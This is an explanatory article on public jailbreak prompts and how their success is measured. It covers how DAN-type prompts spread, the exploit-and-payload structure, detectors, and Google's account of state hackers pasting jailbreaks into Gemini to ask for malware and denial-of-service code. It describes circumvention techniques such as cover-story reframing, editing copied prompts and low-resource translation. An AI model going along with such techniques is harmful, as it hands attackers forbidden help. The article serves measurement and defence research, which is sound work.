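# How attackers reuse public jailbreak prompts, what they do after a refusal, and how to measure real-world jailbreak success

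## Jailbreak prompts, refusals and sessions

A jailbreak prompt is text written to make an AI model produce output that its training or its developer's filters are meant to block. Public jailbreak prompts, which anyone can copy, have circulated on forums, websites and code repositories since at least early 2023. Researchers have mostly studied them in the laboratory, by running them against a model and tallying its responses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) objected that much of the discussion of AI misuse by attackers was "confined to theoretical research" and might not match what attackers do. The gap is widest after a refusal, because a laboratory test usually stops there or continues by a fixed rule, unlike a person.

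### Why a chatbot refuses

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models to refuse certain requests. The model learned to judge from a request's wording whether the user meant harm, and then either complied in full or refused outright. This worked on openly malicious requests but poorly on disguised ones. For example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

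OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 shifted from judging the user's question to judging the model's answer. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for safety and another for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two, so a plainly unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is. The model can answer directly, decline and suggest something else, or give general guidance without the operational detail, an answer that Yuan and colleagues call a safe completion.

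Safe completions make refusals harder to recognise. If someone asks for working malware and gets a polite overview of computer security, the reply is a refusal even though it contains no apology. A refusal here means any response that withholds the requested help, whether it comes from the model or from a filter around it.

The filters are separate from the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes those around Fable 5, one of the company's Claude models, as classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor an interaction and block the model from responding when they detect a dangerous request or output. Input filters check what goes into the model before it answers, while output filters check what it has written and can cut an answer off partway. The user may not be able to tell which filter blocked a response, or why. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models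 in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover files and search results as well as the latest message, so content the user never typed can trigger a block.

Anthropic also sets these filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the user meant harm, and a count of attackers based only on refusals will include programmers fixing their own code.

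The more jailbreak attempts a model refuses, the fewer the filters around it have to catch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves roughly one request in twelve for OpenAI's other layers, which are classifiers and an offline search for misuse afterwards.

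An account ban, by contrast, applies to the user and outlasts the request. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, written for developers who build products on its models, says that OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Developers can also attach a code to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the rest. OpenAI evidently expects some banned users to return. It asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that it may also ban a user's other accounts and take steps against new ones.

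A newer measure falls between refusing a single request and banning the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A jailbreak prompt may therefore work for a researcher testing it from an unflagged account but fail for an attacker who has been flagged.

### Exploit and payload

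Most shared jailbreak prompts have two parts. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to detect such prompts as they change, calls them the exploit, which is the wording crafted to fool the model, and the payload, which is the forbidden instruction or question. It writes the full prompt as *e* ‖ *p*, the text of the exploit joined to the text of the payload.

Suppose a library runs a chatbot that refuses to reveal how any novel ends. One reader spends several evenings writing a long preamble that makes the chatbot drop this rule. The preamble is the exploit, and the question she adds at the bottom, "Who did it in the book I borrowed today?", is the payload. She posts the preamble online with a blank where the question goes. Anyone with a library card can then paste it in and ask about another book, without knowing why the preamble works or how to write one.

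This is only worthwhile if the exploit works with many payloads. Piet and colleagues call such exploits general-purpose or universal, and contrast them with single-purpose jailbreaks, which work for only one request. Since a single-purpose jailbreak takes new effort every time, they expect attackers to use it less, and they believe that most jailbreaks seen in the wild so far are universal. The economic reasoning is sound, but their data cannot confirm it because they built their dataset from universal jailbreaks. They gathered these largely from places where people post prompts for others to use, which wouldn't include a jailbreak someone used for a single private request.

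Finding a jailbreak and using one take different skills, and Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, published in July 2026, scores them separately. "Discoverability" measures how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique, and anything already public receives the full score. "Ease of weaponization" measures how much effort and experience with language models an attacker who has the technique still needs to turn it into a working attack. An attacker who copies a public prompt skips the work of discovery but still needs the knowledge to tell good output from bad. If sorting the output takes an expert, the jailbreak scores lower on the scale for how much it gives the attacker.

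A jailbreak prompt that someone copies may not work on the model they are using. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to service the next day. It said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, but that it expected people to find many minor ones.

### Attempts, sessions and success rates

An attempt is one message sent to obtain forbidden help. A session is one continuous conversation or working period with a model, but "continuous" needs a cut-off, and studies choose different ones.

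*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of how households use ChatGPT, counts a new session when someone returns to the same conversation after more than an hour. This rule split 263,008 conversations into 409,133 sessions. A thirty-minute rule would have produced 4.9% more sessions and a two-hour rule 4.4% fewer. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) starts a new session after thirty minutes of inactivity. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of searches made by AI agents, sets the limit at ten minutes and also counts a new session when the topic changes.

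None of these studies is about attackers, and the exact cut-off matters little for ordinary use. It matters more for abandonment, which means ending a session after a refusal without trying again in that session. Suppose a user is refused at noon and returns to the same conversation at 12:45 with a new version of the request. The user has abandoned the first session under the thirty-minute rule, but not under the one-hour rule, which puts both attempts in the same session.

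A conversation, a login and a person are also different units. One person can hold several accounts and open a dozen conversations from each, and several people can share one login. The user identifiers that OpenAI offers developers carry over between its APIs or between sessions only if the developer sends the same identifier again. The end of a session therefore doesn't show that the person gave up, since they may have continued in another one.

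Attack success rate, the usual measure of how well jailbreaks work, is successful attacks divided by all attacks. The result depends on what counts as one attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, counts responses. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of filters, counts conversations. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) counts requests, and treats a request as successful if any response to it is. If a person sends ten messages over two sessions and gets the forbidden answer once, the rate is 10% by message, 50% by session and 100% by person.

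Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the term "attack success rate" is misleading because the published figures mostly give the share of *goals* that an attacker reached, after anywhere from one to several hundred tries per goal. In one published comparison they examine, one method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model, but the first had 392 responses per goal to choose from and the second had only one.

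An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows the size of this effect. They sent 50 forbidden requests, without jailbreaks, to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023 that anyone can download. With one response per request, none succeeded. When they collected 100 responses to each unchanged request, half of the requests had at least one response that passed an automated judge, which checked whether the model had refused and how specific and convincing the answer was. Some of the responses were incoherent or off the subject, and a model this old and small is a poor guide to the rate on a current commercial chatbot. But the experiment does show that a model that refuses a request once may still answer it on a later try.

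A measured success rate depends on how success is defined. Nguyen and colleagues also tried translating requests into languages for which models have little training text. A simple check for refusal phrases put this method's success rate at 96.0%, while the stricter judge put it at 2.7%. They read the 50 selected responses from one of the three models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

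The denominator of a jailbreak success rate can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues found that an earlier study's 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no provider's policy would reasonably forbid. A model that answers that request has not been jailbroken. The MLCommons benchmark partly addresses this problem by also sending every request without a jailbreak and reporting both rates.

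### What a refused user can do

A user who has met a refusal has five options. The list is this reference's own, and later sections use it.

- *Stop.* The user ends the session and makes no further attempt. Google's analysts described one state-backed group that did this with Gemini, Google's chatbot, after a copied jailbreak prompt failed.
- *Resend* the same text. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, so an identical message can bring a different reply.
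- *Rephrase.* The request stays the same and the words change, with no new reason given for asking. The Google analysts saw attackers both rephrase and resend, without success.
- *Reframe.* The user repeats the request with a cover story that makes it look legitimate. This goes straight at the weakness Yuan and colleagues describe, a model that judges the apparent intent.
- *Switch.* The user takes the refused request to another account, product or model.

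Users can combine these options, for example by inventing a cover story and trying it on a different model. Innocent users do all five as well. Anthropic's help page tells people whose requests its filters have blocked that they can edit the message and retry, which looks like rephrasing in a log. By default, when a filter on Anthropic's Fable models blocks a request about hacking techniques, the app reruns the request on a less capable Claude model, which has its own safeguards. A log may therefore show the same request on two models even though the user didn't choose to switch.

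Stopping and switching are the hardest to tell apart, and which of them an observer can see depends on what data the observer has. The company that runs the model has every message sent to its service and the account behind it. Google's analysts could also match Gemini activity to threat actors, the people or groups that security analysts track for malicious activity, because they already followed those groups' infrastructure. But when a user leaves for a competitor, the company's record ends just as it would if the user had lost interest.

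Outside researchers usually work from public datasets of conversations because, as Piet and colleagues note, privacy restrictions make testing on providers' real traffic infeasible. These datasets show what people typed after a refusal within one conversation, but seldom who they were or what they did next. A third source is the logs that investigators recover from attackers' own machines. These can show one attacker's activity across several models, which is hard to see from a company's data or a public dataset, but they exist only for attackers who kept records and lost control of them. All three kinds of observer can help establish whether attackers stop after a refusal or continue in another session.

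## Public jailbreak prompts: how they spread and whether copies work

Most of what researchers know about the spread of public jailbreak prompts comes from ChatGPT's first year. For *Do Anything Now* (2023, final version 2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, including 1,405 jailbreak prompts. The collection, called JailbreakHub, draws on 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three prompt-sharing websites. One of the websites, JailbreakChat, carried only jailbreak prompts and let users vote on how well each one worked.

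Shen and colleagues identified jailbreak prompts largely by the tags posters gave them, such as "Jailbreak". Many of the 1,405 prompts they collected were probably of little use to anyone but the people who wrote them. When Piet and colleagues built their own dataset from JailbreakHub, they kept only about a third of the entries they examined. Most of the entries they rejected were long role-play stories written for a single purpose, which would not work with a different payload.

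### How the prompts spread

Shen and colleagues looked for copying by comparing the text of every pair of prompts. They used Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and linked two prompts if their similarity score was above 0.5. Only 0.457% of pairs met this threshold. They then used the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in networks, to identify 131 groups of prompts that had more links to one another than chance would produce. The paper calls these groups "communities", but the term refers to similar texts, not to people.

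About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people pass on prompts that work and that the others soon disappear. This is plausible, but size and duration would tend to go together anyway, because a family that circulates longer has more time to collect variants.

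The earliest and most widespread family grew from a prompt called DAN, short for "do anything now", which asks ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. It appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. New families usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord. One family took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection.

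Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once. Only 28 kept posting for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. From September 2023 onwards, more than three quarters of the jailbreak prompts came from websites, where visitors could find them without joining a forum. These figures don't measure how many people copied the prompts, because copying a post into a chatbot leaves no trace on the forum.

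### Whether copies worked in 2023

To test whether the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 larger families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They paired these 55 prompts with 390 questions, 30 on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and sent every combination five times to each of six models, for a total of 107,250 messages per model.

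Five prompts had success rates of at least 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for that whole time.

Across all 55 jailbreak prompts, GPT-3.5 answered an average of 68.5% of the questions. Even this overstates the prompts' effect, because the model answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak prompt, including most of those on political campaigning, legal opinions and financial advice, three of the 13 topics. On questions about illegal activity, which it usually refused, the prompts raised the share answered from 5.3% to 51.7%.

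There were too many responses for the researchers to read, so they used another language model, ChatGLM, to classify whether each response answered the question. They checked it against 400 hand-labelled responses. With no examples, ChatGLM was right 60.5% of the time and classified far too many responses as answering the question. With 15 examples, it was right 89.8% of the time, and its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out, so the averages are probably close to what human judges would have found.

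A yes-or-no judge of this kind can also miss successful jailbreaks. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the simple judging prompt from the same study, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on 330 deliberately difficult responses, none of which contained an obvious refusal. The judge correctly identified none of the successful jailbreaks.

Shen and colleagues also repeated their test on two later versions of GPT-3.5:

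| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak prompt | Average of the 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 13, 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 6, 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, users who pasted in one of these prompts were much less likely to get an answer than users who asked the question directly. The new version refused even when the question inside the prompt was 1 + 1, so it was apparently reacting to the jailbreak itself. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

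An edited copy of a prompt could get past the safeguard when an exact copy failed. Randomly changing a tenth of the words raised the highest success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Less popular prompts also worked slightly more often. The 129 prompts from outside the 11 larger families had an average success rate of 16.2% in November, and three of them still worked more than 80% of the time.

A prompt written for one chatbot often failed on another. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, tested 85 existing prompts on four chatbots, replacing "ChatGPT" with the name of the chatbot they were testing. They report average success rates of 21.12% on GPT-3.5, 7.13% on GPT-4, 0.63% on Microsoft's Bing Chat and 0.40% on Google's Bard.

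These percentages do not match the design the paper describes. Five questions per topic, each sent with 85 prompts over ten rounds, make 4,250 messages per topic on each chatbot. But the results table lists 400 successes as 23.53%, which implies only 1,700 messages. If 4,250 is correct and the success counts are complete, the average on GPT-3.5 falls to about 8.4%, and both Bing Chat and Bard fall below 0.3%. The chatbots rank in the same order with either total.

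Deng and colleagues think Bing Chat and Bard resisted jailbreak prompts better because of filters. When a message opened with a forbidden question, both chatbots stopped within about five seconds, much less time than they took to write a normal answer. This suggests that a filter was checking the text while the model wrote it. A prompt designed for ChatGPT might therefore fool the model behind Bard, but the filter could still block the answer. The Chinese chatbot Ernie also suspended users' accounts after repeated failures, which is partly why the researchers left it out of this test.

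Few public prompts worked on every model. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 public prompts, leaving out those that forum users had voted down, and tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. Only four avoided a refusal more than half the time on average across the three models. The five broad types of prompt had average success rates between 20% and 29%, even though the researchers counted anything short of a refusal as a success.

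That is far below the 68.5% that Shen and colleagues found on GPT-3.5. Part of the gap probably comes from the questions, because the lower figures come from a list that covers subjects such as malware and hate speech but leaves out the legal and financial advice that GPT-3.5 gave freely. The prompts differed too, since the higher figure covers only the larger prompt families.

### What people did when asked to jailbreak a chatbot

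Yu and colleagues also ran one of the few studies of people writing jailbreak prompts. They recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT and divided them equally into "novices" and "experts", based on how much the participants said they knew about jailbreaking. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They saw no example prompts, could try as often as they liked and could stop at any time. Half of them could ask ChatGPT for help writing their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference to the best result they achieved.

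Nearly all the experts imitated existing jailbreak prompts, often reusing a familiar cover story or the name of a character such as DAN. The paper reports the number as 41 participants, or 95.3%, but the expert groups had 46 members, which would make it 89.1%. The reported percentage would be correct for 41 out of 43.

The study shows that people who know about public jailbreak prompts draw on them even when nobody shows them one. Some participants imitated these prompts closely and others loosely. Because their task was to devise prompts, the study can't show how many would otherwise have simply pasted in a public one.

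Of the 46 novices, 39 began by typing in the forbidden request unchanged, and GPT-3.5 refused every time. Then 21 of them made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but these also failed. Some later reframed the request, for instance by claiming that they needed a fake story to protect people from misinformation. Everyone who tried a cover story about protecting people got at least one detailed answer. So someone who had never seen a public jailbreak prompt could still invent one that worked on GPT-3.5.

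The participants were also persistent, making at least 766 failed attempts, or more than eight each on average. But they had agreed to join a jailbreaking study, would get a $15 gift card whether or not they succeeded, and risked nothing by failing. An attacker worried about losing an account may stop much sooner.

### A simulated year of copying

Piet and colleagues wanted to test jailbreak detectors on prompts that changed over time, as they would on a real service. They had no access to a provider's traffic, so they used JailbreakChat's votes to estimate which prompts people would have copied each day. They found 188 archived snapshots of the site from February to December 2023, took 76 reusable exploits from them, and calculated each exploit's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) day by day.

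Their model has two kinds of user. Novices want any prompt that works and are most likely to come across a popular one. Experienced users follow the latest discussions and choose whatever is gaining votes. Each prompt *i* gets a weight φᵢ, which depends on its net votes vᵢ:

Novice: φᵢ = max(vᵢ, 0)

Experienced user: φᵢ = max(dvᵢ/dt, 0)

Here dvᵢ/dt is the rate at which the net votes are rising. The probability that a user picks prompt *i* is its weight divided by the total weight of all *m* prompts on the site:

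P(i) = φᵢ / (φ₁ + … + φₘ)

Suppose the site lists three prompts. Prompt A is old and popular but has begun to lose votes, while prompt C is new and rising fast.

| Prompt | Net votes | Change per day | Novice picks it | Experienced user picks it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | −3 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| B | 300 | +5 | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| C | 200 | +15 | 20% | 75% | 47.5% |

The researchers drew ten prompts for each day. Each draw was equally likely to follow the novice rule or the experienced one, so the last column averages the two. C has the fewest votes but accounts for almost half of the simulated use.

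This produced 3,000 jailbreak prompts. The researchers added about 900 from JailbreakHub and 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots. Most of the exploits came without a payload, so the researchers gave each of these a different one, because a detector might otherwise have learned to recognise a few common payloads instead of the exploits.

They then trained a small language model on only the first month of data to tell jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. As the prompts changed, the share of attacks this fixed detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

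Weekly retraining solved most of the problem without anyone having to label the new prompts. Each week, the current detector labelled the latest prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers trained the next week's detector on those labels as if they were correct. With 0.1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, this cut the share of attacks the detector missed from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining with correct labels did no better.

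Self-training works only if the prompts change slowly. A detector can label this week's prompts correctly if they look much like last week's, but it may label a new kind of exploit as harmless, and the next detector trained on those labels may then repeat the mistake. Self-training also needs enough labelled data at the start. When the researchers began with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of attacks, even though they allowed three times as many false alarms.

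For new kinds of exploit they built a second system, active monitoring, which tests what a prompt can do rather than checking what it looks like. When a prompt has produced a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected exploit from its payload. The system tries the exploit with ten other payloads, each asking for a different kind of harm, and classes the prompt as a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five kinds. A librarian could test the reader's preamble from the earlier example in the same way, by putting questions about other books underneath it. If the chatbot kept giving away endings, the preamble would be the cause.

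At a false alarm rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreak prompts that had produced harmful answers. The self-trained detector did better on the dataset as a whole, missing only 0.2% at the same false alarm rate. Both systems caught a smaller share of two kinds of computer-generated attack that were new to them. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%.

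The study is limited evidence about copying because it simulated most of its attacks from votes, assuming that people reuse public prompts rather than observing them do so. An upvote might represent one use, a hundred or none, and the equal split between novices and experienced users is a guess. Votes can also be out of date, since people have little reason to change an upvote when a prompt stops working.

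The simulation may also understate how quickly jailbreak prompts changed. According to Shen and colleagues, JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, the simulated autumn attacks are mostly spring prompts, which would make self-training look more effective than it would be on a real service. Direct evidence of copying has to come from records of use, such as Google's account of attackers who pasted public prompts into Gemini, or from matching public prompts against real conversations.

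### How long a copied prompt lasts

The only dated measurement of how long public prompts keep working seems to be from 2023, on GPT-3.5. Most of the prompts that worked on the June version failed on the November one. Whether a prompt still worked therefore depended less on its age than on when OpenAI next updated the model, so one posted in February could have lasted most of the year, while one posted in October might have lasted only a few weeks.

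No comparable test appears to exist for 2026 models, so there is no current figure in days or months. More recent studies give some idea of whether old prompts still work. Huang and colleagues tested 11 published jailbreak methods, including a collection of handwritten DAN-type prompts, on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Overall, newer models in the same family were harder to jailbreak.

Their test used the same judge throughout, so a change of judge did not cause the decline. Some methods scored well below the figures their inventors reported, because Huang and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it fully answered the forbidden question.

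Old prompts can still work very well on small models that anyone can download. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a test of 73 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub, research papers and other sources. They succeeded in 49 of 53 completed runs on the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, but in 1 of 55 on a small DeepSeek model. Another 20 Gemma runs timed out, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate from 92% to 67%.

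DAN-type prompts also had some success in a contest where people tried to break a model's safeguards. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports a success rate of 31.8%, excluding one unusually easy task. Because DAN-type prompts can include new variations, this figure doesn't show how often an exact copy of an old prompt would work.

Fixed attacks do much worse on recent commercial models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested ready-made techniques for disguising a forbidden request, with roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. The techniques succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04%). Single messages that tried to persuade the model succeeded more often, at 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded most often.

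Like prompts copied from a forum, these disguises do not change when the model refuses. The percentages are per attempt, so someone who sends thousands of messages might still get an answer.

A well-known prompt pasted unchanged into a leading chatbot today will probably fail on the first try. If the provider keeps retraining its filter, the filter could also block many new prompts as soon as they appear, provided they resemble older ones. A prompt unlike earlier ones, or one its users keep private, may work until the provider notices it. But a prompt that works on a downloaded model will keep working as long as people use that copy, because the developer cannot update it.

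## Google's January 2025 report: copied prompts and an abandoned session

In 2024, Google's analysts saw some attackers copy a public jailbreak prompt, paste it into a chatbot and ask for something forbidden, behavior that Piet and colleagues could only simulate. Google Threat Intelligence Group described these cases in its report on Gemini, published on January 29, 2025. A Google spokesperson quoted in TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* said the research took place during 2024.

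The findings are therefore about two years old, and both the chatbot and the attackers have changed since. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, opens by describing how threat actors are moving beyond basic prompting to using autonomous groups of AI agents.

### How Google found the attackers' prompts

Google Threat Intelligence Group looked at government-backed hackers, known as advanced persistent threats, and at people running information operations. Information operations are coordinated, deceptive attempts to influence people online, for example through fake accounts.

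Google matched activity on Gemini to technical signals it already associated with these groups. Analysts then reviewed the groups' prompts with help from a language model. Google doesn't say how many prompts they reviewed, how many of those a person read, or how often the language model misjudged a prompt.

It does give the number of groups it saw using Gemini from four countries:

| Country | Hacking groups | Information operations groups |
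|---|---|---|
| China | more than 20 | 3 |
| Iran | more than 10 | 8 |
| North Korea | 9 | none listed |
| Russia | 3 | 4 |

These groups used Gemini mostly for ordinary tasks such as fixing code, translating text and looking up companies. Google doesn't say how many of them tried a jailbreak.

The report covers only the Gemini web app. Its findings don't extend to developer interfaces, where attackers can write programs that send requests to a model, which makes it much easier to try a prompt hundreds of times.

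They also leave out anyone Google had not identified. Groups careful enough to escape Google's notice may also have been better at jailbreaking. The report also mentions ordinary criminals, who advertised jailbroken models on underground forums and used manipulated video and voice recordings in email scams, but it doesn't describe how any of them reacted when Gemini refused a request.

### Copied prompts and repeated requests

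Google Threat Intelligence Group saw "a handful of cases" in which threat actors pasted public jailbreak prompts into Gemini. They changed little except the final instruction, where they asked for things like basic ransomware or other malware. Google says that Gemini refused and that all of these attempts failed.

Threat actors also rephrased requests or sent the same request several times, again without success. Google doesn't say how many times they tried, or whether these were the same groups that pasted in the public prompts.

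Google concluded from these cases that it had seen no "original or persistent attempts" to attack the model through its prompts. It doesn't define "persistent", but someone who sends the same message over and over is persistent in the everyday sense, so Google probably means a sustained effort to develop a prompt that works. If so, the finding shows that attackers put little work into each new try, not that they gave up at the first refusal.

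Repeated requests don't always follow a refusal. One North Korean group asked Gemini for code to record from a webcam. Gemini supplied several versions, but the group kept asking, which the analysts thought might show frustration with the answers. Counting repeated requests as jailbreak attempts would include this group's, although the report mentions no refusal.

### The group that asked for a denial-of-service tool

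Google describes only one jailbreak case in detail. An unnamed government-backed hacking group copied public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added simple coding tasks. One task was to encode text from a file and write it to an executable, a file that runs as a program. Gemini replied with Python code for converting Base64 to hex, two common ways of writing data as plain characters. Programmers often convert between them.

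The group then asked for the same code in VBScript, a scripting language for Windows, and Gemini refused. Google doesn't explain why the language made a difference. A filter may have treated VBScript as a warning sign because malware authors have often used it. It may also have reacted to the whole conversation, including the jailbreak prompt at the top.

The same group used a different public jailbreak prompt to ask Gemini for Python code for a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or server with traffic from many computers until it stops working. Gemini refused, and the group "abandoned the session and did not attempt further interaction".

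Google's report doesn't make clear how many times the group asked for the denial-of-service tool. It first lists the tool among the tasks the group added to copied prompts, then describes a request for it under a different prompt. This could be one request mentioned twice, or a second try after an earlier failure. Lazzaro (2025), in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks*, took it to mean that the group had tried several public prompts to get the tool. Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI* described a single request.

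If Lazzaro is right, the group failed to get the tool, swapped one exploit for another and asked again before it left. If there was only one request, the group left as soon as Gemini refused it, though it had probably carried on after an earlier refusal over the VBScript code. Google gives no times and doesn't say whether all of this happened in one session.

### Whether the first jailbreak worked

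Google presents the whole example as a failed jailbreak, but Gemini answered the first request. Whether that answer counts as a successful jailbreak depends on the scoring rule.

A judge who only checks whether Gemini complied would score this exchange as a successful jailbreak, but one who looks for forbidden content would not, because code that converts Base64 to hex is harmless. Gemini would probably have written it for anyone who asked. Sending the same request without the jailbreak prompt, as the MLCommons benchmark does, would show whether the prompt made a difference, but Google doesn't report trying this. If Gemini gave the same answer, the request shouldn't count as a jailbreak attempt.

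The VBScript request asked for the same harmless code, so the refusal may have been a false alarm. Counting it as a blocked attack would make Gemini's safeguards look more effective than they were.

Suppose the group made exactly three requests, one message each: the conversion, the VBScript version and the denial-of-service tool. The attack success rate could then be any of these:

| Scoring rule | Successes | Attacks counted | Success rate |
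|---|---|---|---|
| Any code counts as success; count every request | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Only harmful code counts as success; count every request | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Only harmful code counts as success; count only requests for harmful code | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Any code counts as success; count the group once | 1 | 1 | 100% |

None of these rules measures how much the answer helped the group. The group wanted to put encoded text into an executable, and the conversion code may have been all it needed or only a small part of that. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget that attackers readily use such models to write code that is not malicious in itself. Her example was a Chinese group that asked Gemini for code to read Windows event logs remotely. An administrator might want the same code, but it is also useful to someone who has broken into a network.

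In a more troubling example from the report, a North Korean group asked Gemini for code that detects whether a program is running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. Security analysts often use virtual machines to study suspicious software safely, and malware that detects one can avoid doing anything harmful until the analysts have finished. Gemini supplied short snippets for simple checks. Google doesn't mention a jailbreak prompt in this case, so a count of successful jailbreaks would leave it out, even though the group got help with hiding malware.

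### What the abandoned session shows

The denial-of-service case is an example of abandonment, but it doesn't follow that the group gave up on getting the tool.

Google's statement that the group "did not attempt further interaction" could refer to that conversation, that account or Gemini as a whole. Google might have recognised the group on a second Gemini account if the group had used infrastructure the analysts already knew. But Google could not have seen the group ask another company's chatbot, or a model running on the group's own computers.

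The report has plenty of evidence that such alternatives were available. The analysts found that APT43, a North Korean group, had visited several public AI chatbots. They thought Russian groups might be avoiding Gemini because they preferred other Western models, used Russian ones or ran models themselves. Sellers on underground forums were advertising jailbroken models, including WormGPT, which they promoted as "uncensored". None of this shows that the denial-of-service group switched to another model.

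Google may also have contributed to the group's silence. It says it disrupts threat actors who misuse Gemini, but doesn't say whether or when it acted against this group. The analysts evidently saw the group leave the session on its own, but if Google closed the account soon afterwards, the group could not have returned to it.

The group may have lost interest or found a denial-of-service tool elsewhere, since such tools were available long before chatbots. A single session can't show which explanation is right or how common abandonment is, and Google doesn't say how many other sessions ended the same way or continued after a refusal.

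### How much a run of failures can show

Google reports no successful jailbreaks among the attempts it describes, but it doesn't say how many attempts there were, so readers can infer little about how well the safeguards worked.

Suppose that "a handful" meant five attempts, that each had the same probability *p* of success, and that the result of one had no effect on the others. The probability that all five fail is (1 − *p*)⁵. To find the highest success rate compatible with five failures at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

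(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The true success rate could well be close to zero, but five failures are too few to rule out a rate as high as 45%. At that rate, an observer would still see five failures in a row about one time in 20.

More failures would narrow the range:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
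| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is unlikely for copied prompts. A filter that detects a particular exploit will probably block it every time, whatever the payload. Five messages with the same exploit may therefore provide little more evidence than one, and a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%.

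The result also depends on the scoring problem above. If one of the five attempts were the Base64 request and a judge counted it as a success, the upper limit would rise from 45% to 66%.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when nobody in a small trial has a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a simple formula for this case. But a formula can't correct for side effects the researchers missed, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

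Analysts may miss successful jailbreaks because they are harder to find than failed ones. A failed attempt usually ends in a refusal, which is easy to search for, but a successful one may look like any other conversation in which a user asked for code and got it. Google doesn't say how its analysts searched, so it's impossible to know how many successes they might have missed.

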